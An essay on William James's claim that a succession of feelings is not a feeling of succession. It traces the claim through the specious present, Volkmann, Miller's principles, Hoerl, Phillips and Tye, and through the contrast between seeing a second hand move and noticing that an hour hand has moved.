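# The experience of succession and the succession of experiences: William James's distinction and its use in theories of consciousness

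## What James wrote and the problem it raised

Philosophers and psychologists of time perception distinguish a succession of experiences from an experience of succession. A succession of experiences is two or more experiences that occur one after another, whether or not anyone notices their order. In an experience of succession, someone perceives one thing as following another. Suppose a pianist plays C and then D. A listener who hears C and, a moment later, hears D has a succession of experiences. If she hears D follow C, she also has an experience of succession. She could hear both notes and miss their order, as she would if C had left no trace in her by the time D arrived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), if the hearing of C and the hearing of D are "two entirely separate experiential episodes", they do not amount to hearing C give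 way to D.

The best-known statement of the point comes from the American psychologist and philosopher William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890): "A succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession." Philosophers have since used it in debates about how we can perceive anything that lasts, and about whether consciousness is continuous or comes in separate episodes. The sentence appears more than twenty pages into chapter XV, "The Perception of Time", and is easiest to understand in light of what James argues earlier in the chapter.

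### From the string of beads to the saddle-back

James begins by asking where our notion of the past comes from. It cannot come from memory, because remembering something as past already requires that notion. He shared the empiricist view that ideas derive from experience, so he looked for an experience in which pastness itself is present to us.

He first imagines a mind that lacks any such experience, whose consciousness is a string of separate, bead-like sensations and images. Quoting the Scottish philosopher James Mill, he says that such a mind would know only the present instant, and that each state would be gone for good once it ended. He compares its consciousness to a glow-worm's spark, which lights the point it covers and leaves everything else dark. James concedes that such a creature might still act sensibly if the mechanism behind its images produced them in a rational order. It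 could give an apt speech while aware only of the word on its lips. He doubts that a highly developed practical life could go on like this, but he finds it conceivable. If he is right, sensible conduct over time does not by itself prove that anyone has experienced a succession.

In our own minds, by contrast, James says that every state contains an echo of the objects just past and perhaps a fainter foretaste of those about to arrive. He uses letters to stand for the objects. A thought of A to G is followed by a thought of B to H, then one of C to I. At each step the oldest letter drops out and a new one comes in.

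James adopts the term "specious present" for the short stretch of time that we experience together as present. He contrasts it with the strict present, the durationless boundary between past and future. We conclude on reflection that this boundary must exist, but he thinks nobody ever experiences it. The specious present has duration, so someone listening to a song hears a whole bar as present, and someone watching a meteor sees its whole path as present, although the earlier notes and positions are strictly past by the time the last one arrives. It is called "specious" because part of the recent past seems to us to be present.

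James credits the term and both examples to "Mr. E. R. Clay", who did not exist. In *A Brief History of Time-Consciousness* (2009), Holly Andersen and Rick Grush identify the author as E. Robert Kelly, who published *The Alternative* anonymously in 1882 after retiring from the cigar business. They also show that the English philosopher Shadworth Hodgson, a friend of James, had described much the same thing four years before Kelly.

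Kelly even had his own version of James's sentence, in a passage that James does not quote. Divide the time of a very brief visible motion into five equal parts, A to E. During A, the rest of the motion has yet to happen. During C, the part that filled A is over, and the parts that will fill D and E are still to come. At no instant is the whole motion there to see. Kelly concluded that a series of perceptions, each taking in one portion of the movement, does not amount to "a perception of motion", no matter how quickly they come. He took it that we do see motion, and inferred that what we perceive at any time must cover an interval. (The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid had reasoned from the same starting point a century earlier to the opposite conclusion, that strictly we never perceive motion.)

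James describes the experienced present as "no knife-edge, but a saddle-back", on which we sit and look in two directions into time. He also gives it a bow and a stern, like a boat. He claims that we feel an interval as a whole, and that attention afterwards picks out its beginning and its end, rather than that we feel one end, then the other, and infer that some time lies between them. James supports this by comparing time with space. He argues that unless the parts already came to us as parts of a time, attention could only find them different, and we would have no motive for calling the difference one of before and after.

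James also notes that in the laboratory, when signals, movements and clicks come very fast, an observer may not know which came first, or may get the order backwards, yet never doubt that the whole series took time. People can evidently feel a duration without being able to sort out the succession inside it. He thought the specious present might last from a few seconds to a minute.

### The sentence and its target

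After describing how time appears, James asks why we perceive it at all. He introduces a readily available answer with a quotation from the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. According to Helmholtz, sensations of light and sound only symbolise the waves that cause them and do not resemble them. Time-order is the one exception. Perceptions occur in time just as events do, so their order can be a true copy of the order of the events. For example, the sensation of thunder follows the sensation of lightning, just as the sound reaches the observer after the light.

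James quotes Helmholtz as saying that the order of our perceptions can match the order of events. He says that one feels an almost instinctive impulse to go on from this to a complete theory of how we know about time. On this theory, outer events follow one another and stamp a like succession on the brain, and the brain's successive changes produce matching changes in the mental stream. The stream feels itself, so it must feel the time-relations of its own states, and because these are copies of the outer time-relations, it must know the outer ones as well. Succession would then become known simply by taking place. James rejects this theory. In the quoted passage, Helmholtz does not claim that the match explains our knowledge of the order, and James adds that step himself as the tempting mistake.

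James finds the theory "too crude". For the sake of argument, he grants that the world stamps its order on the brain and the brain stamps its order on the mind, but he denies that the mind would know that order as a result. He writes that the gap between a mind's changes being successive and the mind knowing that they are is as wide as the gap between object and subject in any other case of knowledge. The fact that one's states occur in an order doesn't produce knowledge of that order, just as the existence of a tree doesn't produce knowledge of the tree.

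Straight after the famous sentence, James concludes that since we have a feeling of succession as well as successive feelings, we must treat it as "an additional fact requiring its own special elucidation". He does not doubt that people experience succession, but he denies that this is explained by the fact that their experiences come one after another. Suppose we know that the listener heard C at noon and D a second later. For James, that leaves open whether she heard D follow C, so a theory that explains only the first fact leaves the second unexplained.

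James takes the reasoning for this from Wilhelm Volkmann, a psychologist of the school of the German philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart. Volkmann argues that when idea B follows idea A, consciousness has only exchanged one for the other. The fact that B came after A is not contained in either idea, and no third idea has been introduced that could contain it. He concludes that thinking of the sequence must be a different act from thinking A and then thinking B.

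So far, Volkmann has supplied the argument for James's point. He then adds that if we are to think of A and B as one after the other, "we must think them both at once". This claim is stronger, and the argument does not obviously support it. If neither A nor B contains the "after", something has to take in both, but Volkmann assumes that it does so at a single time. James agrees, and says that we must know the past together with the present, "during the 'present' spot of time". This assumption is now called the principle of simultaneous awareness: to be aware of a succession, one must be aware of all of it at one moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Izchak Miller formulated it in 1984, and many philosophers and psychologists have held it.

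James Ward, a British psychologist whose *Encyclopædia Britannica* article James quotes next, expressed the requirement as a diagram. One line represents succession, with events A B C D E placed in the order they happen. On that line, the presence of B means the absence of A and C. A second line, at right angles to the first, represents simultaneity, or what someone has in mind at one time. To have the succession in mind, a person must somehow have two or more of A, B, C and D in mind together.

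In James's adaptation of the drawing, the horizontal line represents the stream of thinking. The length of a perpendicular raised at any point on it represents the stretch of time the person is thinking of at that point. For the two notes, the perpendicular at the point where D sounds would have D at its foot and C a little way up. James compares this to a camera's screen, where a flat image shows the depth of a wide landscape.

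### James's explanation: fading processes in the brain

If every point of the stream carries a perpendicular, some feature of the brain at every moment must account for it. James proposes that this feature is the gradual fading of the activity a stimulus leaves in the nervous system. The duration of a brain process can't be the explanation because, as James has just argued about feelings, a process can last without its duration being felt. People can notice details in a visual after-image that they missed in the object itself. They can also "hark back" to a sound and understand its meaning several seconds after it has stopped, though after a minute they can no longer recall it. At any moment, then, the brain contains the fading activity of several recent processes along with the process now at its peak. When D sounds, the activity that C started is still present in weaker form. According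 to James's law, the amount of overlap determines how much time we feel has passed, and which processes overlap determines which events seem to fill that time.

James uses the idea to interpret some odd cases. While dozing off, he would see someone in the room at one stage of an action, then wake a few seconds on to a later stage and feel that a long interval had passed. He conjectured that sleep had abruptly put out the fading trace of the first sight, so that he had to recall it from memory, like something from long ago. He also cites a patient whom the German physician Grashey had described. When the man looked at a written word through a small window in a sheet of paper that uncovered one letter at a time, he could name each letter but could not put the first and second together. He could not recognise a familiar object, such as a key, by running a finger over it, but he named it easily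 if he could touch it with several fingers at once. James thought that the man's felt present must have shrunk along with his grasp of the impressions in it.

Neither case is strong evidence. The first is one man's introspection on the edge of sleep. In the second, the patient's memory was too short for him to assemble a word, but he might still have heard one click follow another. Grashey's description, as James gives it, does not show whether he could.

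James imagines the Creator making a man whose brain already contains fading processes like those in any other brain, just as people used to suppose that He made Adam with a navel, the sign of a birth that never took place. The man's first real stimulus would overlap with these processes, and he would feel, in the first instant of his life, that he had already existed for some little time. On this view, the feeling that time has passed depends wholly on what is in the brain now, so a person could have it without having had any earlier feelings. James had already used the heading "The feeling of past time is a present feeling" for the part that contains the famous sentence.

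In a long footnote James goes through the rival theories of Herbart, Volkmann, the German psychologist Theodor Lipps and others. He complains that most of them describe the signs by which we put impressions in order but never show why the order should be one of time. The same objection applies to his own theory. A strong process and a weak one running side by side might produce the experience of a loud note and a soft one sounding together rather than in succession. Ward, whom James quotes in the same footnote, had noticed a related difficulty. If faintness marks distance in time, we ought to confuse a vivid event further back with a faint one nearer the present. Ward proposed that each movement of attention from one item to the next leaves its own residue, and that these residues, his "temporal signs", fix the order.

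James says he does not pretend to know why such a feeling should result from such a combination of brain processes. He offers the overlap of those processes as an elementary law, without calling it an explanation. He thus proposes a possible cause of the additional fact but leaves open what that fact consists in.

### A duration in each instant

In the first half of the chapter, James treats the unit of perceived time as a duration, and the durationless present as an abstraction that nobody experiences. In the second half, he writes that this same duration "is pictured fairly steadily in each passing instant of consciousness". Readers have often discussed the tension between these claims, since it is strange that each instant should contain an entire specious present if nobody experiences an instant.

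One way to resolve the problem is to distinguish the time we perceive from the time our perceiving takes. The saddle-back then describes what appears to us, while the instants belong to the state of mind in which it appears. James suggests this distinction in his closing summary, where he calls duration "the object of the intuition" and says the intuition is realised at every moment of that duration. A momentary experience could then present several seconds of music.

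Andersen, in *The Development of the 'Specious Present' and James' Views on Temporal Experience* (2014), grants that a reader of this chapter alone might take James to mean that, but she argues that this reading is wrong. In her view, other parts of the *Principles*, especially those on the stream of thought and the consciousness of self, show that he took the experience itself, as well as its content, to come in units longer than an instant. That may well have been his considered opinion. But the diagram of perpendiculars and the case of the newly created man both work at single points of time, so they fit her reading awkwardly unless James was using "instant" loosely for a short piece of the stream. Given this ambiguity, it is unsurprising that philosophers with opposed theories of time perception have kept something like his specious present.

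### Earlier versions, and the word "feeling"

The thought predates both James and Kelly. The philosopher Christoph Hoerl collects several variants in *A Succession of Feelings, in and of Itself* (2013), the earliest from Herbart, who wrote in 1834 that succession in representation is not a represented succession. Kant comes close in a note to the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), where he distinguishes the representation of something permanent from a permanent representation, though Hoerl cautions that Kant had larger aims there. An earlier passage of the *Critique* is closer to the case of the two notes. Kant says there that if I try to think of the time from one noon to the next, and always drop the earlier parts from my thought as I go on to the later ones, I will never arrive at a complete representation.

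Kant and Herbart wrote about representations, James wrote about feelings, and later writers use the word "experience". Barry Dainton wrote in 2008, for instance, that a succession of experiences is one thing and an experience of succession quite another. Hoerl warns that such changes of vocabulary may bring different ideas of what perceiving is. A representation is always of something, so it is natural to distinguish how long it lasts from how long a time it represents. The two are much harder to distinguish in a feeling, such as a throb of pain, and some of the later disagreement over James's sentence comes from this difference between representations and feelings.

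James's chapter leaves two large questions. The first is what makes an experience one of succession, if hearing C and then hearing D is not enough for hearing D follow C. The second is whether experiencing a succession requires a continuous consciousness, or whether one made up of discrete episodes could do it too. James contrasted our consciousness with a string of beads, and he held that the lingering of earlier objects gives it the continuity of a stream. He thought that when we count off the passing moments, "now! now! now!", only our acts of noticing are discrete, while the sensation underneath is continuous. Yet his own series, A B C D E F G and then B C D E F G H, goes forward in steps. Neighbouring states share most of their contents, but each could still be a separate state that represents its neighbours.

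## What follows from James's sentence, and what does not

James wrote that a succession of feelings is not a feeling of succession "in and of itself". Some later writers left that phrase out. The American philosopher Charles Strong wrote in 1896 that a changing consciousness is not the same thing as a consciousness of change, and the Kant scholar H. J. Paton wrote in 1929 that a succession of ideas is quite different from an idea of succession. Hoerl argues that leaving out the phrase changes the claim.

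The qualified claim is that not every succession of experiences is an experience of succession. Someone can have one experience after another without ever experiencing their order. The unqualified claim is that an experience of succession does not consist of a succession of experiences. If that is true, when a listener hears D follow C, that experience is not made up of her hearing of C and her hearing of D.

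The unqualified claim does not follow from the qualified one. A heap of bricks is not, in and of itself, a house, but a house may still consist of bricks. Similarly, one can deny that hearing C and then D is always enough for hearing D follow C, and still think that when someone does hear D follow C, her experience consists of hearing C and then hearing D. Extensionalists, who hold that an experience of succession is itself spread over time and has earlier and later experiences as parts, take this position. Retentionalists, who hold that an experience of succession is momentary or very brief but has a content that covers a stretch of time, accept both claims. People have often quoted James's sentence in favour of retentionalism, but both camps can accept it as he worded it.

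A retentional theorist can accept that experiences come one after another. Suppose the pianist plays C, D and E. The listener may have one experience in which D is present and C is just past, and then another in which E is present, D is just past and C is a little further back. Hoerl points out that these have to be two experiences, because they present the same note in incompatible ways. The later one replaces the earlier one, and each is by itself an experience of succession. For the extensional theorist, the successive experiences are instead parts of a longer one.

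### When do experiences add up?

James's qualified claim is hard to dispute. Ian Phillips (2018), in *Consciousness, Time, and Memory*, calls it "beyond reproach". If one person hears C and someone in another building hears D a second later, there has been a succession of experiences, but nobody has heard D follow C. The same can happen when one person has both experiences. In Phillips's example, someone hears a robin early in the morning and a nightingale late in the evening. She knows that the nightingale sang later, but she has not heard its song follow the robin's.

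The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related case from Barry Dainton, who defends an extensional account. Five people stand in a line beside a tennis court with their eyes shut, and each in turn opens them for a moment. Together they have a succession of five glimpses of the game, but none of them sees anything move. Dainton uses the case against the view that our own consciousness is a series of static glimpses. The case is weaker against that view than it looks, because the five people have no memories in common and no glimpse affects the next. It shows that a succession of glimpses is not enough for seeing motion, but it can't show which of these missing things would make the difference.

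Phillips then asks when successive experiences do make up an experience of succession. A natural answer is that they do when one person has them close enough together in time. None of the examples counts against this, because the robin and the nightingale sang many hours apart and the other cases involve more than one person. But Phillips reports that most writers on the subject dismiss this answer as obviously wrong.

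Phillips had explored it ten years earlier in *Perceiving Temporal Properties* (2008), which imagines a pianist who plays C, E and G quickly, as short separate notes, and on another occasion plays only the G. The listener hears a G both times, but the first time she hears it as following the other two notes and can attend to the whole series. According to what Phillips calls the "simple-minded" account, the only difference between the two occasions at the moment she hears the G is that she has heard C and E in one case and two beats of silence in the other. The account therefore doesn't need to add anything to the present moment to explain the difference.

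The account lacks a criterion for "close enough". If the phrase means only "close enough to make up an experience of succession", the account is true but explains nothing. One possible limit comes from the difference between movements we can see and movements too slow for us to see, which Hoerl uses in what he calls the individuation argument.

### From "together" to "at one moment"

Those who reject the simple-minded account usually say that an experience of succession must grasp the two notes together. Volkmann, with James's approval, went further and required that it grasp them at the same time.

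That step depends on an ambiguity in the word "together", which can mean "in one experience" or "at one time". The first and last goals of a football match belong together as parts of one match, although they happen at different times. If experiences can last, a single experience could include hearing C and hearing D in the same way. Volkmann does not consider this possibility in the passage that James quotes.

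The German philosopher Hermann Lotze reached the same conclusion by arguing that we have to compare two things to know that one is later than the other. *Lotze on Comparison and the Unity of Consciousness* discusses his general argument about comparison, in which one and the same thing must form the idea of *a*, then form the idea of *b*, and also be conscious of how they differ. This requires a single comparer, which can form the two ideas one after the other. But when Lotze writes about time, in a passage that Phillips quotes, he also requires *a* and *b* to be "absolutely simultaneous objects of a knowing" that embraces them in one indivisible act.

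Lotze's demand is plausible for judgements. Someone who judges that the nightingale sang after the robin presumably has both birds in mind at the time. But she can make that judgement late in the evening without ever having heard one song follow the other, so comparing two sounds in thought is not the same as hearing their succession. Lotze needs a further reason to think that hearing D follow C involves an act of comparison. Even if it does, and the act is indivisible, it need not occur at a single moment. The philosopher Geoff Lee thinks there are experiences that have no shorter experiences as parts (atomic experiences), but that each still takes a little time, because he identifies them with brain processes, which always take time.

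### Miller's two principles

Izchak Miller gave the dispute its modern terms in a 1984 book on Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. He thought that two principles had shaped how philosophers think about our awareness of time. The first, which he called the principle of presentational concurrence, is that a content before the mind occupies the same stretch of time as the act of presenting it. When a traffic light changes from red to green, for example, we see red and then green, and our seeing unfolds alongside the change. The second is the principle of simultaneous awareness. In Miller's formulation, no succession of awarenesses, however close together, can by itself account for an awareness of succession, which must derive from "simultaneous features of the structure of that awareness".

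Miller's formulation of simultaneous awareness makes two claims, both stronger than the qualified claim. The first is that successive awarenesses are never enough by themselves, even when one person has them a fraction of a second apart. The second, which is stronger still, is that simultaneous features are required. Someone could accept the first and reject the second by holding that the experiences of C and D need some further connection, but that it links an earlier experience with a later one.

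The two principles conflict over any succession that takes time. If a listener hears C and D over the course of a second, presentational concurrence implies that her experience of the succession lasts about a second, while simultaneous awareness implies that she is aware of the whole succession at one moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes presentational concurrence as initially the more plausible of the two, but many philosophers and psychologists have given it up in favor of simultaneous awareness. Simultaneous awareness seems to explain how an experience of succession differs from a succession of experiences, because in an experience of succession the listener is aware of everything at once. It also replaces the puzzle of how experiences at different times can belong together with the more familiar puzzle of how experiences at a single time can. The German psychologist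 William Stern had already rejected simultaneous awareness as a dogma in 1897.

According to Hoerl, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher objected that Miller sometimes confuses his principle with the claim that there can be instantaneous acts of experience. The two are separate because an experience could have all its important features simultaneously and still last half a second.

Hoerl doubts that a retentional theorist should accept the principle. Husserl denied that the retention of a past note is simultaneous with the consciousness of the present one, and said that it would make no sense to call it so. On Hoerl's reading, Husserl was describing the structure of what an experience presents, and the elements of that structure are not the kind of thing that can be simultaneous or successive. Similarly, it would be odd to ask whether a battle's place in the plot of a novel is simultaneous with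 a treaty's. If Hoerl is right, even retentional theorists, whom the principle seems to suit best, can do without it.

### The missing premise

Phillips suggests that one reason James and Husserl found the principle so compelling is a thought experiment. It seems conceivable that two listeners could hear C, E and G in the same order and at the same quick speed, but that only one of them would experience their succession. Husserl thought so, and if he was right, what a person has just heard does not determine whether she experiences a succession.

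Phillips distinguishes a weak version of the principle from a strong one. On the weak version, the listener's recent past isn't enough, and something further must be true of her at the moment she hears the G. On the strong version, the facts about that moment are sufficient, so her recent past has no place in the explanation. Phillips shows that the second listener's deafness to succession would at most support the weak version, because hearing a succession may require both a certain past and something more.

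Phillips thinks James and Husserl meant the strong version. James's chapter on time supports this, since he claims there that our feeling of the time just past depends entirely on what is happening in the brain now.

The strong version requires a further premise, that a person's experience at any moment is independent of what happened at other moments. The best-known form of this idea is Bertrand Russell's argument in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) that the world could, logically, have sprung into being five minutes ago, exactly as it then was. Phillips extends this to a world that came into being only an instant ago. He also sketches how someone might defend the premise. The physical state of the world at a moment does not logically depend on its state at any other moment. And if what someone experiences at a moment depends only on the physical state of the world at that moment, then her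 experience does not depend on her past.

The second half of this defence is the doubtful one. Whether someone is waltzing at a given instant depends on what she does just before and just after, so a perfect copy of her body at that instant would not settle the question. If having an experience is more like waltzing than like having a certain weight, no momentary copy of a brain settles what its owner is experiencing. James's example of the newly created man therefore does not support the premise, because only someone who already accepts the premise has a reason to be sure that the man would feel he had a past.

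Phillips also argues that the strong version is false. He imagines that in his first instant the newly created man hears a G as following C and E. In the next instant the man hears a G as following two beats of silence, while correctly remembering what he experienced an instant earlier. If each moment of experience is independent of the rest, nothing rules this out, yet Phillips doubts that we can make sense of such a life. A defender of the strong version could answer that the case is possible but no normal brain would produce it. Phillips accepts that his argument would need more defence to be decisive.

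Phillips's other main argument concerns a single long note. If we can always imagine someone who has the same successive experiences without experiencing succession, we should be able to imagine this for successive phases of the note, and then for shorter phases within each phase. Eventually we would have to imagine someone hearing a mere instant of sound, cut off from everything before it. But the philosopher John Foster thought it inconceivable that a sensation of sound should not be a sensation of a period filled with sound, and Phillips agrees. He concludes that the division has to stop somewhere, that the simple-minded account must be right for times shorter than that, and so that even the weak version of the principle does not hold in every case.

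A retentional theorist can reply that an instantaneous experience could present a sound that lasts. Phillips answers by appeal to introspection. He says that when we reflect on how long our experiences last, we have only the apparent duration of their objects to go on, and he denies that experience could systematically differ from how it seems on careful reflection. *Diachronic Unity and Temporal Transparency* defends the view he attacks, arguing that the duration of an experience could coherently differ from the duration it presents. It also explores the idea that we have no introspective access to how long our experiences last. If that idea is right, introspection cannot settle the matter, and the argument about the long note would persuade only someone who already doubts that an instantaneous experience can present a duration.

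### The unity argument

Besides the individuation argument and a causal argument about how earlier experiences affect later ones, Hoerl finds in the literature what he calls the unity argument. It starts from the observation that when a listener hears D follow C, her hearing of C and of D have a kind of unity that a mere succession of experiences lacks. What does that unity consist in?

James writes that "to our successive feelings, a feeling of their own succession is added". The philosopher Michael Tye takes him to mean that a further feeling binds the others, and objects that this leads to a regress. Suppose the listener has a feeling of C, a feeling of D and an added feeling of their succession. Something then has to unite the added feeling with the other two. If that takes yet another feeling, the same problem arises again, without end. Tye adds that we find no such binding feeling when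 we introspect. Someone who sees a red flash and then a green one is aware of the flashes and their order, not of two experiences and their order.

Tye concludes that we should stop looking for a relation that unites the experiences, because there is only one experience. We can call it a feeling of C, a feeling of D or a feeling of D following C, much as one sentence can be about a dog, about a cat and about the dog's chasing the cat. He also treats a whole waking day as a single experience, but the argument about two notes doesn't require that. He accepts James's sentence but rejects what he takes to be James's account of the extra fact. This may be unfair to James, whose diagram of perpendiculars has the earlier and later notes in a single state of mind. James's word "added" suggests a separate feeling more strongly than the rest of his theory does.

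Tye's reasoning counts against the extensional account only if a relation that unifies experiences must itself be a further experience. This isn't obvious, since two bricks can touch without a third brick to join them. Dainton holds that the experiences of C and D are co-conscious, meaning that the listener has them together, and he treats co-consciousness as a basic relation about which there is little more to say. Tye complains that such a relation is just a name for whatever bundles experiences together and explains nothing. Phillips similarly thinks that talk of co-consciousness amounts to a blunt denial that each moment of experience is independent of the ones before it.

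Hoerl agrees that the word "co-conscious" explains little here, but he thinks an extensional theorist doesn't need it. In his view, Tye's assumption seems compelling only to someone who already holds a representational view of perception. On that view, an experience has a content, somewhat as a newspaper story does, and is accurate if things are as the content represents them. What someone experiences depends on features of the experience itself, and she could have that experience even if nothing in the world matched it. It is then natural to ask which feature of her experiences represents C and D as successive, and to expect that feature to belong to one experience with a single content.

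On the relational view, by contrast, perceiving is a relation of awareness between the perceiver and the things themselves. Hoerl borrows the philosopher John Campbell's comparison of perception to looking through glass that needs constant adjustment to stay transparent. The brain's work is like that adjustment. It lets the perceiver see what is on the other side, rather than painting a picture on the glass. What she experiences then depends on which things are there to be seen or heard.

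Hoerl thinks that the relational view leads naturally to an extensional account. By the time D sounds, C is over, so the listener can no longer be aware of it in the relational sense. (A distant supernova is different, because the observer can first be aware of it when its light arrives, long after the explosion.) The listener was aware of C and is now aware of D, so her awareness of the two must itself take time. Her hearing of C and her hearing of D belong together because they are successive parts of one longer experience, and no feeling has to be added to bind them. Tye's argument therefore begs the question against anyone who starts from the relational view.

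James rejected the theory that we know the order of events because our perceptions copy it. Hoerl says that the extensional account would return to this theory if the order of our experiences represented the order of events by resembling it. We would then first have to be aware of the order of our own experiences, which is no easier to explain than awareness of the order of the notes. On the relational view, the listener is aware of the succession itself for as long as it lasts, and her experience does not represent it through its own order.

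Hoerl's reply shows that the unity argument does not refute the extensional account. It doesn't show that the extensional account is true, and he says that he has not argued against the retentional one. The two accounts are also less closely tied to particular theories of perception than they first appear. A representational theorist could hold that experiences last for some time, and Foster and Dainton, the best-known defenders of the extensional account, both hold that we are directly aware of mental things rather than external ones. Hoerl suspects that the choice between the two accounts may depend on general arguments about perception that are not specifically about time.

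Taken alone, James's sentence rules out the theory that people experience succession simply because their experiences come in an order. Anyone who accepts it and believes in experiences of succession must say what else they involve. The sentence does not imply that such experiences exist. James separately claims that we have them, and Philippe Chuard, who holds that our experiences are a series of snapshots, can accept the sentence and deny that claim. The sentence is also compatible both with a consciousness that flows without a break and with one that consists of separate episodes, provided that two episodes in a row are not always enough for an experience of succession.

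## Seeing movement and noticing that something has moved

A person who is awake and paying attention can have a succession of experiences without an experience of succession, as when she watches the hour hand of a clock. Someone who watches the second hand sees it move. Someone who watches the hour hand from two o'clock until three can see where it is the whole time, but she never sees it move. She notices that it has moved because she remembers where it was.

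John Locke wrote in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that after a while we perceive that the hands of clocks and the shadows on sundials have moved, but we do not perceive the motion itself. C. D. Broad gave the comparison its usual form in *Scientific Thought* (1923). Seeing a second hand moving, he said, is "a quite different thing" from seeing that an hour hand has moved. He thought we could no more describe the first experience to someone who had never had it than we could describe red to a man born blind. Russell wrote in *An Outline of Philosophy* (1927) that seeing an arm move quickly from left to right is quite unlike seeing it on the right and remembering that it was on the left a little while ago.

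The difference between watching the second hand and watching the hour hand is a problem for Thomas Reid's view that, strictly, we never perceive motion. According to Reid, we see where a moving body is now and remember the places it passed through. Phillips objects that this describes well how we know the hour hand has moved, and so doesn't explain how the second hand is different. The usual reply distinguishes two kinds of memory, as James did. When we recollect something, we bring it back after it has dropped out of consciousness. What we hold in "primary memory" never dropped out, and still belongs to the rearward part of the present. The viewer would then recollect the hour hand's old position but hold in primary memory the position the second hand has just left. Anyone who replies this way keeps a role for memory in seeing movement, but accepts Broad's claim that watching the two hands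 involves different kinds of awareness.

### A limit on how long one experience can last

Broad and Russell explained the contrast by appeal to the specious present. Hoerl calls his reconstruction of their reasoning the individuation argument, because it depends on where one experience ends and another begins. The argument assumes that a single experience can cover only a short stretch of time. In that time the second hand travels far enough for the viewer to tell its first position from its last, so one experience can reveal the movement. The hour hand does not travel far enough, so however long she looks, none of her experiences covers a visible change of position. She can detect the change only by comparing what she sees now with what she remembers.

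Suppose the smallest turn of a clock hand that a viewer can detect is one sixth of a degree. The tip of a ten-centimetre hand then moves about 0.3 millimetres, which is roughly the finest detail that normal eyesight can resolve from a metre away.

| Hand | Turn in 1 second | Turn in 12 seconds | Time needed to turn one sixth of a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second hand | 6° | 72° | 1/36 second |
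| Minute hand | 0.1° | 1.2° | 1.7 seconds |
| Hour hand | 0.008° | 0.1° | 20 seconds |

If the specious present lasts one second, the viewer should see only the second hand move. If it lasts twelve seconds, she should also see the minute hand move, because in that time it turns seven times as far as it must for her to see movement. Most of us cannot see the minute hand of an ordinary clock move, so on these figures the specious present must be shorter than 1.7 seconds. If the hands were twice as long, half the turn would shift the tip by the same distance, and the minute hand would move far enough in only about 0.8 seconds. Hoerl accordingly allows that we may just be able to see the minute hand move on a big enough clock.

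The argument also applies to changes other than movement. Russell imagined watching a chameleon slowly change colour. The shades at the beginning and end of one specious present look the same, so the viewer sees no change. After a while, though, the shade she remembers is plainly different from the one in front of her.

If the argument works, it explains when successive experiences are close enough together to make up an experience of succession, which the simple-minded account did not. They must fall within the period that one experience can cover. The argument also counts against Tye's claim that a whole waking day is a single experience. Tye allows that sleep divides experiences. His example is someone who hears *re* as he falls asleep and *mi* as he wakes. The man remembers *re* while he hears *mi*, but does not experience the transition. Hoerl replies that the same is true of someone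 who watches an hour hand without having slept: she remembers the hand in one place, sees it in another, and never experiences the transition. Tye could answer that the gap in consciousness divides the sleeper's experiences, and that the missing transition is only a sign of the division. But the passage Hoerl quotes emphasizes the missing transition.

The philosopher Sean Kelly objected that a specious present of a few seconds cannot explain how we perceive motion, since we can follow an aircraft for several minutes as it takes off. Hoerl answers that we see the aircraft move within each of those short periods. It is a separate question how the successive experiences join into an apparently unbroken stream. Someone staring at the hour hand notices no breaks in her experience, even though no single experience reveals the movement. So a limit on how much time one experience can cover does not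 imply that consciousness stops and starts.

The argument is weakest in its step from the contrast between the clock hands to a limit on the length of an experience. Perhaps the visual system does not respond to movement below a certain speed, whatever the length of an experience. Phillips himself mentions evidence that it can respond to motion as such, without first registering a change of position. William Stern reported experiments in which the pressure on a frog's limb increased very gradually. The frogs did not react, even when the pressure shattered the limb. Stern thought that they felt the pressure but noticed no change in it, because too little changed within the time one experience covers. Hoerl concedes that the result may only be about the frogs' physiology. Likewise, the detectors of the visual system may explain why one clock hand visibly moves and the other does not.

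### Does the second hand look still for a thirty-sixth of a second?

Delia Graff Fara raised another objection to the explanation in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites* (2001). Suppose the hour hand looks still over any twenty seconds because we cannot see a turn as small as a sixth of a degree. The second hand turns by the same amount in a thirty-sixth of a second, so it should look still over any thirty-sixth of a second. A minute is made up of 2,160 such periods. If the hand looks still in all of them, it is hard to see how it could ever look to be moving, yet a sweeping second hand appears to move constantly.

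Fara concluded that we perceive the hour hand's tiny movements but fail to notice them. Phillips, in *Indiscriminability and Experience of Change* (2011), gives two reasons to reject this. Fara compared the hour hand to a friend's lightened hair, which we may see without noticing the change. But we notice the change in the hair once someone mentions it, whereas nobody can get us to see the hour hand move by pointing at it. Her reasoning would also apply to any threshold, however small. There would then be no limit to how small a change we could see, and a microscope would only help us notice what we could already see without it.

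Phillips thinks the puzzle arises from imagining experience as a zoetrope, a spinning drum in which a strip of still pictures gives the impression of a moving figure. On that model, an experience of movement is a series of very brief experiences, each with a static content that does not depend on the others. The experience during any thirty-sixth of a second would then have to present the hand as still. Phillips argues instead that the content of each brief experience depends on the longer experience it belongs to. If the viewer has a second-long experience of the hand turning through six degrees, then during any small part of that second she experiences the hand in the middle of that turn. A thirty-sixth of a second of experience on its own might reveal no change, but as part of the longer experience it does not present the hand as still. Phillips compares this with dancing, since nobody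 could dance for just one nanosecond, but someone may be dancing during a particular nanosecond because it falls within a longer dance.

He adds that over such short periods the content of the experience is unspecific. The viewer sees that the hand is moving between two places she can tell apart, without seeing exactly where it is at each instant or whether it speeds up on the way. Tye says something similar about blurred vision. A person without his glasses may see that a stamp is squarish without seeing its serrated edge. So the hand appears to be on its way from one place to another, and it is a mistake to ask exactly where it appears to be at an instant.

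Hoerl considers whether the slowest minute hand that we can still see moving would appear to move in jerks. It would do so only if its movement were visible during some part of the specious present and invisible during another. But this hand only just covers a detectable distance in the whole specious present, so we can't see it move in any shorter part. It should therefore seem to move steadily, though in a very indefinite way.

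These replies show that we can have limited eyesight and still see constant motion, but they do not establish that experience has the structure Phillips describes. Introspection might be unable to detect a pause of a thirty-sixth of a second, in which case the hand never seeming to stop would be weak evidence that it never looks still. We also cannot use the puzzle to choose between the retentional and extensional accounts. Phillips prefers the extensional account, but says that a retentional theorist can accept the main part of his solution as a claim about the contents of experience.

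### How long is the specious present?

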